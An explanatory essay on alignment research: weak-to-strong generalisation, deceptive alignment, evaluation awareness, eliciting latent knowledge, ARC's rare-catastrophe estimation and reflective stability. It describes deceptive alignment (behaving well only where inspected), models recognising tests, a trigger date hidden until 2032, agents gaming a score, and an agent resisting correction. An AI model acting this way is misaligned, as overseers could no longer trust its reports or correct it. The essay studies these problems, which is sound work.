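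That is nearly a complete solution to this problem, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents also cheated on the score in ways that Anthropic hadn't anticipated. Anthropic now thinks the main bottleneck is designing measures that such agents can optimize without overfitting. PGR can't be that measure for a superhuman agent, because someone has to know the correct answers to calculate it.

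Other improvements have been smaller. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to labels the weak model is confident about. In one test, a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised students of 7 and 14 billion on questions about baking, philosophy, engineering and academic life. A separate preference model favoured these students over their starting versions 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for students trained on ordinary weak labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method helped most when supervisor and student were close in size, but overseers need a method that still works when the gap is wide.

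### Why a student can do better than its supervisor

Two theorems from 2024 explain how this is possible. In the first, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

All three are average squared differences. Suppose a weak supervisor values houses with an average squared error of 25, of which 9 comes from overvaluing houses with gardens and 16 from misreading odd phrases in the advertisements. The student's representation of houses includes gardens but not those phrases. When it fits the supervisor's valuations as closely as it can, it learns the first mistake but can't learn the second. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor by 16, and its own error is 25 − 16 = 9.

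The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student is able to express the correct answers.
- It can also express any blend of two functions that it can express. This holds if developers retrain only the model's last layer, and in that case the gain exactly equals the disagreement.
- Training finds the closest possible fit to the supervisor's labels.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the first and third assumptions hold only approximately. Its error terms shrink as the student's representation improves and the amount of data grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result from predicting numbers to choosing between categories.

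Overseers can measure how much a superhuman student disagrees with their labels without knowing the right answers. But they can use the theorem to tell from that disagreement how much the student has improved on the labels only if they know that the student can express the right answers. A student that couldn't take account of a house's location would also disagree with its supervisor, and its valuations would probably be worse than the supervisor's.

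The second theorem relies on similar cases having similar answers. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more. A student that represents the meaning of sentences has trouble copying the rule's mistakes, because if it calls "an incredible waste of time" positive, it will probably also mislabel paraphrases that the rule labelled correctly.

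The theorem needs two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning that it usually gives a text and its paraphrases the same label. The data must also have a property called expansion: any large enough group of correctly labelled texts must have neighbours among a large enough share of the wrongly labelled ones. If the supervisor is wrong on a fraction α of a category, the student contradicts the labels on a fraction d, and c measures the expansion, a perfectly robust student's error rate is at most

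d + α(1 − 1.5c)

With α = 10%, d = 8% and c = 0.8, this is 6%, so the student must beat its supervisor. More disagreement weakens the guarantee here but strengthens it in the first theorem, so disagreement alone isn't a sign of quality. Disagreement helps when the student tries to match all the labels but can't match the wrong ones.

Lang and colleagues tested the rule on real film reviews and reported the worst of five training runs. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled only 4%. Among positive reviews, the measured expansion was much lower, and the student did no better than the rule, mislabelling 35% compared with the rule's 33%. Among reviews the rule hadn't labelled, the student mislabelled 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, so it had learned something beyond the rule.

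Both theorems also show which mistakes the student can copy. In the first, it copies any mistake it can express. In the second, it can copy a mistake that covers a whole group of similar cases, because there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct it. If economists consistently underrate one kind of risk, every forecast involving that risk will carry the same wrong label. Systematic human errors are of this kind, and a superhuman agent could probably express all of them.

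This suggests that the method should eventually fail as students get stronger. Burns and colleagues observed the opposite trend, with larger students copying fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. To reconcile the two, a forum post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that imitating a weak system exactly can take far more ability than the system has, just as emulating an old games console takes a much more powerful computer than the console itself. Copying may therefore become easy only when the gap in ability between student and supervisor is wider than any yet tested. The post suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels, however many there are. Similarly, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds which imply that supervisors should be accurate and well calibrated, and that students should not train for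 too long on their labels.

### Why the experiments may flatter the method

Pretraining had already exposed the students in these experiments to a great deal of human writing, including good answers to questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the students knew. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation by proving that weak supervision can draw out knowledge from pretraining in simple two-layer networks. But nobody has written examples of superhuman economic planning for a model to learn from. The forum post concludes that the best human work in the training data may be roughly the ceiling for this method. Other methods, such as training against a proof checker, can take a model further.

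Pretraining also makes it easier for a language model to imitate people than small models, because it has seen many examples of how people judge things, including their typical mistakes, but very few of how a particular small model mislabels data. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that copying the supervisor may therefore be a greater danger with human supervisors than with the small models in their experiments.

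The student also couldn't influence the supervisors' mistakes, because each small model labelled a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces the work that its supervisor judges, so training can steer it towards work that the supervisor overrates, as happens in reward overoptimisation. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted people's preferences, but didn't optimise a model against those predictions. Even without such optimisation, gains can fail when people's preferences differ from those in the training data, a problem that *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines.

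The supervisor might also be misaligned, for instance if developers use one AI model to train the next. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that the stronger model could inherit the misalignment, but does not test this, for lack of suitable data.

### Two aims that fit the same data

A student that answers every question correctly may still have the wrong aims. Suppose engineers want clean water and train an agent to run a city's waterworks, with a monitoring station in every district. During training, clean water and good station readings always go together, so the agent could learn to aim at either and earn the same reward.

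An agent that learns to aim at good readings shows goal misgeneralisation. It remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

Suppose the agent also understands that the engineers will retrain it if they find dirty water anywhere, and that retraining would mean fewer good readings in the long run. It then has a reason to keep all the water clean while anyone might be checking. Behaving well for this reason is called deceptive alignment. It requires an aim that extends beyond training, some understanding of how training works, and an expectation that good behaviour now will let the agent pursue its own aim later.

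| The agent | Training, with a station in every district | A test it recognises, in a district without a station | Ordinary use, in a district without a station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants clean water | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Wants good readings and ignores the inspectors | Clean | Dirty | Dirty |
| Wants good readings and expects inspectors to retrain it | Clean | Clean | Dirty |

More varied tests catch the second agent, but not the third. Retraining the second agent may not fix it either. Once the engineers have penalised it for dirty water in districts without stations, the first and third agents both fit all the data, so the retrained agent could become either.

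### Systems that behave alike in every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this. The theorem assumes that testers see only finitely many interactions, that the system's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is being tested, and that two possible sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in all the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, testers cannot determine from such tests which aims the system has. More data from the same tests wouldn't help, because both sets of aims would produce the same results.

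The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because anyone who grants that two systems behave identically in every test has already granted that the tests can't separate them. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce the bad system, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. It does clarify that a clean test record establishes only that the system belongs to the group of systems that would pass.

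Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training on examples to fine-tune a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model then complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but could behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that a model can easily be taught this behaviour, but not that models usually develop it without such training.

The paper also limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two, and let I be the information, in natural units, that the available clues give about which situation the system is in. Then, with tests and real use equally likely,

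V ≤ √(2I)

If the clues let an agent guess its situation correctly 55% of the time, whichever one it is in, then I ≈ 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. At 80% accuracy, I ≈ 0.19 and V is at most about 62 points.

If developers could make tests almost indistinguishable from real use, good results would be much stronger evidence that a system is safe. But even a rare failure can cause a catastrophe. To keep the difference in failure rates between tests and real use below 0.1 percentage points, developers would have to prevent the agent from guessing which one it is in with more than about 50.05% accuracy. The tests would also have to include convincing versions of the dangerous situations in which the system could really escape control, and a capable agent may be able to check whether such an opportunity is real.

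### How well models recognise tests

Current models can tell tests from real use much better than that. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models several questions about each record, such as whether the request seemed to come from someone with a genuine need. They calculated the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

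The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model from each company scored highest. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't included, so 0.89 may understate what they can do.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but not that a model in the middle of a task considers whether it is being tested, or behaves differently if it concludes that it is. They also don't rule out that a model hides its ability by answering badly. The records of real use came from public sources, and their style affected the results. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models.

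According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several teams have changed how models behave on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing internal signals linked to test awareness, so at least some models act on the distinction between tests and real use. This isn't yet evidence of deceptive alignment, because a model may behave differently when a test looks artificial without having any long-term aim to protect.

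### What a theory of generalisation would have to predict

For the waterworks agent, a theory would have to give the probability that training produces the outcome in each row of the table. One could argue that aiming at good readings is simpler than aiming at clean water, because the agent receives the readings directly as a number. One could also argue that deceptive alignment is more complicated because it requires reasoning about inspectors, but a superhuman agent would understand inspectors anyway, so the extra complication might be small. Pretraining also matters, because a model that has read about public health may already have a good concept of clean water. Nobody can yet combine these considerations into a reliable probability.

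A useful theory would also have to cover rare cases. The theorems about weak-to-strong generalisation, like the theorems about debate, limit only the average error over situations similar to those in training. A developer would need a guarantee about dangerous situations, based on data from safe ones.

Overseers would have to be able to check its conditions. Lang and colleagues show that people can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but their procedure identifies the supervisor's errors using the correct labels, which nobody has for the thirty-year economic plan.

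Researchers could test such a theory now on smaller gaps, where they know the answers. A good first problem comes from the 2023 experiments, in which, for a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. A theory should be able to predict whether larger students will recover more or less on a new task before anyone relies on it to predict the aims of a superhuman agent.

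## Finding out what a system knows but does not say

A waterworks agent that aims for good station readings, and lets the water go bad wherever nobody measures it, probably keeps track of where the bad water is. If so, the agent already contains the fact its overseers most need. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model internally represents as true but may not report. Overseers who could extract it could ask whether the water is safe to drink and rely on the answer without having to follow the agent's reasoning.

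### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. The vault has too many locks, sensors and motors for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show next if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

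Footage can look good because the vault stops the thieves, because the thieves leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or because the chosen actions tamper with the camera. People can't tell these cases apart. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, something inside it must account for the fake.

Extra cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough search might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues instead propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. They hope it will still answer honestly in cases that nobody can follow.

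Two very different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space. A direct translator looks up the points above the pedestal and reports what is there. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. The two agree whenever people judge the footage correctly. After a theft hidden by a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

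### Three fixes and what defeats them

Christiano and colleagues use a game to test ways of training the reporter. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. A single counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal, because the researchers want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned.

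One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, but a viewer considers only a few others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. But a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred would fit every label and still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human knows about.

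The builder can respond by teaching people more. AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, could do research and explain the results, so that operators learn about transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent. Their counterexample is that training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain it, just as a system may predict how a protein folds without anyone being able to say why. If developers can use only slightly more computing power than the vault system alone requires, its predictor may still know things that the assistants never discover. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people developers can produce within that limit would again fit all the labels.

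In the third proposal, imitative generalisation, a computer searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people then adopt it. This avoids the effort that research would take. However, the most accurate picture might not describe the world in terms of diamonds or robbers, and then the people using it couldn't tell whether the diamond was there.

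Developers could also favour reporters that look more like translators, instead of improving the data as all three proposals do. Favouring the simpler reporter doesn't work in general, because a direct translator has to become more complicated as the predictor does, while a human simulator needs to be only about as complicated as a human. Another option is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage, so it would work with any predictor, whereas a translator fits only one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed a public contest for solutions, describes a human simulator that would escape this penalty. It answers only if it detects that it is attached to the expected predictor, so it looks as specialised as a translator.

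A human simulator can also be used to predict people in other tasks, so contestants suggested checking for this during training and penalising it. But a human simulator might be so scrambled that nobody could use it for anything else, and it would then pass the check.

These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, not that training would actually produce a human simulator. If a predictor already has a clear internal signal for "the diamond is gone", reading off that signal could well be the easiest thing for a reporter to learn. Christiano and colleagues chose the stricter standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear reason why the problem is hard. Nobody has found a solution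 that meets their standard.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, now takes a different approach, which aims to explain mathematically how a network's calculations produce its behaviour. ARC wants to use such explanations to predict what the network will do, including in cases where it has never been run. Its main test problem is low-probability estimation. Given a network, a range of inputs and a definite test for catastrophe, the task is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare to turn up in any practical number of trials.

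Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains why such rare events matter using a simple case of deceptive alignment. A model always works out what year it is and behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Hardly any of today's documents would convince the model that 2032 has come, so the measured risk is tiny, but in 2032 nearly all documents would. Testers could forge newspapers from that year, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them.

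Hilton suggests randomising the details instead. Testers can't predict who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in that name and other unknown details at random. Perhaps one in a trillion of these documents will be convincing, meaning correct in every detail the model checks, and running the model on that many is too expensive. But if testers could see three internal signals, each responding to one detail, and see that the model misbehaves when all three are on, they could estimate the risk without finding a convincing document. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

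The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible saving with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testers who run the model on random inputs need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect a single catastrophe. If they know that the conditions are independent, they can instead estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply. A million trials per condition, or three million in total, should turn up about one case of each. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, and each condition has a 37% chance of not turning up at all. With a hundred million trials per condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total number of trials would still be far below 10¹⁸.

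This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a shared cause makes all three hold together once in ten billion inputs, the frequency of each condition barely changes, and a few million trials would almost certainly look the same as before. But the chance of catastrophe rises to about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times higher. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, that is one catastrophe every ten days instead of one in about three million years. Testers therefore have to use the structure of the network to show that the conditions are independent, and a deceptive model is the kind that might contain such a shared cause.

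### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers believe that understanding a network's structure should never leave them worse off than running it on random inputs. Their matching sampling principle states this more exactly. Let M be a type of network and θ its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a further input x. The principle says that for every such M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε > 0:

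1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), that is, within a constant factor of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the error testers should expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs. G is given a random context so that π has to contain something useful about the network in general. If G had only one number to estimate, π could simply contain that number.

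ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that G's estimates can't rely on unexamined cases resembling examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs (about a million are possible), and the best available argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output. Someone then runs 100 inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing yet shows that the other inputs behave the same way. This caution is appropriate for a system that might behave well only on the inputs people check, even though the estimate looks perverse here. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can give 1 once it has that explanation.

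Another of ARC's examples shows how an explanation can help. A circuit takes 100 bits as input, but its yes-or-no output depends only on the first 10, in no particular pattern. An estimator given this explanation can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average output. A sampler using 1,024 random inputs would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would be off by about 1.1 points and the sampler by 2.2. Structure helps much less in that case, which is why the general principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure.

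The principle is only that an explanation exists. A second version requires a procedure that finds the explanation during the network's training, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

### What ARC had shown by 2026

The clearest results concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, with random weights. It estimates their average output over normally distributed inputs.

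For a single unit, a formula is enough to find the average output. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z follows the standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 100 random trials would typically miss this by about 0.06. In a wide network, each unit adds up signals from many others, so its input is also close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues calculate the means and variances in one layer from those in the layer before. They also track cumulants, further statistics that measure how signals vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. They repeat this until they reach the output, without running any inputs through the network.

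Wu and colleagues proved that if the number of layers is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and the required error ε is small enough, their method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the layers. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². At a width of 1,000, their method needs about a thousand times less computation, apart from constant factors that grow with depth. They also tested it on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide.

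| Networks | Result compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Random, 256 wide, 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better |
| Random, 256 wide, 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Random, 256 wide, 8 hidden layers | Worse when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |
| Small language models, 1 to 4 layers | An earlier ARC method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling |

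The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the present code loses some of the advantage in actual running time.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random trials would take. For events with a probability of around two in a million, that many trials would produce none 99% of the time, whereas the method's typical error was under 30%.

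The last row of the table comes from experiments Hilton describes in his talk. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking an arbitrary word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word, an event with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. ARC's method split the model's final internal signals into two parts and recombined them, so that 1,000 real runs gave a million artificial ones. Importance sampling, which finds inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having chosen them, did better. It doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it would probably fail on a trigger as well hidden as the 2032 one.

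These are advances on a well-defined problem, but a random network has learned nothing, so it has no knowledge to uncover. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the guarantees cover only random weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks that have two layers of weights, one of them trained, and are still far simpler than a language model.

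### The planned pipeline and the objections to it

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes how the parts should eventually fit together:

1. Watch a model's training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
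4. Train the model to reduce that chance until it is acceptably small.

The researchers acknowledge in the post that most of the pipeline doesn't exist yet. For the first two steps, they have no non-trivial example that they fully understand. They have spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and hardly more on what the model should be aligned to.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does when run. If a finished network were scrambled this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Even if that works, it would be of little use to someone who receives a finished model from a developer they don't trust.

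Step 3 also needs a test that recognises catastrophes. ARC suggests a team of AI systems that carefully investigates each output, but a more capable model might learn to fool the team, just as the vault's plans fooled the camera. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection. On an ordinary day the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If that explanation doesn't account for the image today, the overseers should be suspicious, even if they have no idea what happened. This would solve the original problem, since it doesn't depend on a reporter's honesty. But nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture, and the post's author says he can't explain how it would work and doubts that his colleagues can. The detector would also have to distinguish important differences from harmless ones, such as a new camera lens.

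All this assumes that good explanations exist. ARC's researchers believe that when a calculation behaves in a way that would be unlikely by chance, there is always a structural reason. Mathematicians' experience supports this belief, but it is unproved and has bold consequences. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Even if an explanation exists, finding it could be impractical. Christiano thinks explanations very probably exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The work may still be justified, because success would provide something that better testing can't, but overseers can't plan on that success.

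### Reading signals and reading reasoning

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues showed that a language model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Then, using prompts without Bob, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal signals whether a statement is true. When Bob appeared, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it was fitted on.

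That is some encouraging evidence that the worst case in the diamond story isn't the usual one. But the researchers knew all the answers, so their tests could not distinguish a signal for "this is true" from a signal for "people who know the subject believe this". Only the first is useful when those people are wrong. A probe fitted to human labels has the same ambiguity as a reporter trained on them.

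Successful probes are also hard to interpret. A signal that accompanies lies in a thousand examples may cause them, result from them, or be one of several signals that do either. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the field still lacks a general logic for inferring formal claims about mechanisms from such results. ARC responds by dropping the requirement that humans understand its explanations. They might be as large and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm has to use them.

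Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than internal signals and requires no special tools, but a model can leave things out of it. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. In 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what its models were doing.

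### Bengio's Scientist AI

The approaches described so far try to get honest answers out of systems that developers built for some other purpose. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building a system solely to give honest answers. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict, but would have no goals in the world and take no actions. One part would propose theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true.

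It would also keep several theories in play. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and implies that a proposed action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory has a probability of 1% and puts the chance of harm at one half. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

which is six times what the favourite theory implies. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail, which would block an agent's action if the risk exceeded a set limit. The predictor wouldn't gain anything by letting a bad plan through, so the overseers wouldn't be relying on one agent to check another.

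A common objection to proposals like this is that people will turn the predictor into an agent. A user can ask which action would most probably make a company rich, carry it out, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and accept that their system would need rules about its use. In 2016, responding to earlier proposals for AI systems that only give advice, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete them, since an agent can act faster than a person and can choose what to learn next. A company that sold only predictions might therefore lose customers to one that sold agents. Scientist AI is less exposed to this second objection when used as a guardrail, because the company could still sell agents.

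Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, the forecast may cause one, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested scoring the system only when nobody sees its answer. Bengio and colleagues likewise want training to reward only how well the theories explain existing data. This removes the incentive from the training, but it doesn't prove that a very capable network trained this way will contain no goals of its own.

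The guarded diamond problem also applies to Scientist AI. A theory may predict the footage perfectly and contain the fact that the diamond is gone. To answer a question about the diamond, the system has to connect the word "diamond" to the right part of the theory, and it learns what words mean from human writing. Treating those texts as evidence of what their writers believed should help when people later discovered a mistake and wrote about it. When nobody discovered the mistake, the texts fit both "the diamond is there" and "people think the diamond is there", so even a system without goals could learn the wrong meaning.

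## Whether goals survive self-modification and new concepts

Suppose developers succeed in building a waterworks agent that really wants clean water. The agent may later rewrite part of its software or help build its successor, and it will keep learning about chemistry and disease. Any of these changes could leave the city with an agent that wants something else. An agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its goals and safety properties when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

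An agent with a goal usually has a reason to preserve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose an agent's goal is to supply clean water. If it judged the future by whatever utility function it would have then, it could change the goal to supplying any water and expect a perfect score. An agent that meets both conditions would reject this change because it would lead to dirty water. It would also keep a goal that its designers had stated badly, which is one reason it might resist correction. Even an agent that wants its successor to share its goal still needs a way to ensure that it does.

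### Agents that are part of their environment

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, can't express this problem. AIXI receives observations and sends out actions, and nothing in its environment can affect how it makes decisions. It could learn that acid destroys circuit boards, but it couldn't represent the fact that its own thinking happens on one of them. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI also assumes its future versions will keep maximising expected utility.

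Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) collects the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier written down a simple model of this. If π₁, …, π_t are the agent's policies up to time t, the environment determines

ρ(π_(t+1) | π₁, …, π_t)

which is the probability of each policy the agent might have next. Leaving its own code alone is then just one more action with consequences, and the agent has to work out how its future versions will behave, as it does with anything else in the world.

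An agent that is part of the world can't simulate all of it. For example, an agent with a gigabyte of memory can't store a complete description of a world that contains that gigabyte and anything else. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes this as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The true state of the world is therefore not among the hypotheses the agent can consider, but the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that it is.

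An agent also can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares aim for an agent that can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent has to base its trust in a successor on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. People who oversee a superhuman agent are in the same position.

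### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether mathematical proof could provide this trust. Their agents take an action only after proving, in some formal theory T such as the standard axioms of set theory, that the action meets a given criterion.

The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability.

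1. If T proves L, then T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Combining this with L, it proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 for itself. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then P".
4. That statement is L, so T has proved L. By step 1, it also proves P.

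Now suppose that agent A wants to hand over the waterworks to agent B, which uses the same theory T.

1. B will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. A reads B's code and proves that whatever B does, T proves it to be safe.
3. To conclude that B's actions will actually be safe, A needs to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action B might take.
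4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it already proves that the action is safe.

A would therefore need a proof that every available action is safe, including pumping sewage into the mains. Since it has no such proof, it can't approve B, even though nothing is wrong with B. B could even be an exact copy of A. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

An agent could test particular actions one at a time, but that isn't enough for it to hand over decisions to a second agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent that delegates has to accept in advance any judgement the second agent might make.

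Adding the missing assumption to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and it also leads to bad decisions. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

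The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three ordinary assumptions about knowledge: that people know whatever follows directly from what they know, that they know what they know, and that they know whatever the logic proves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, common in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

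### Partial ways round the obstacle

One way for an agent to justify trusting its successors is to give each one a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each theory T_(n+1) be T_n plus the assumption that whatever T_n proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can't justify another by the same argument, and starting with a higher number only postpones this.

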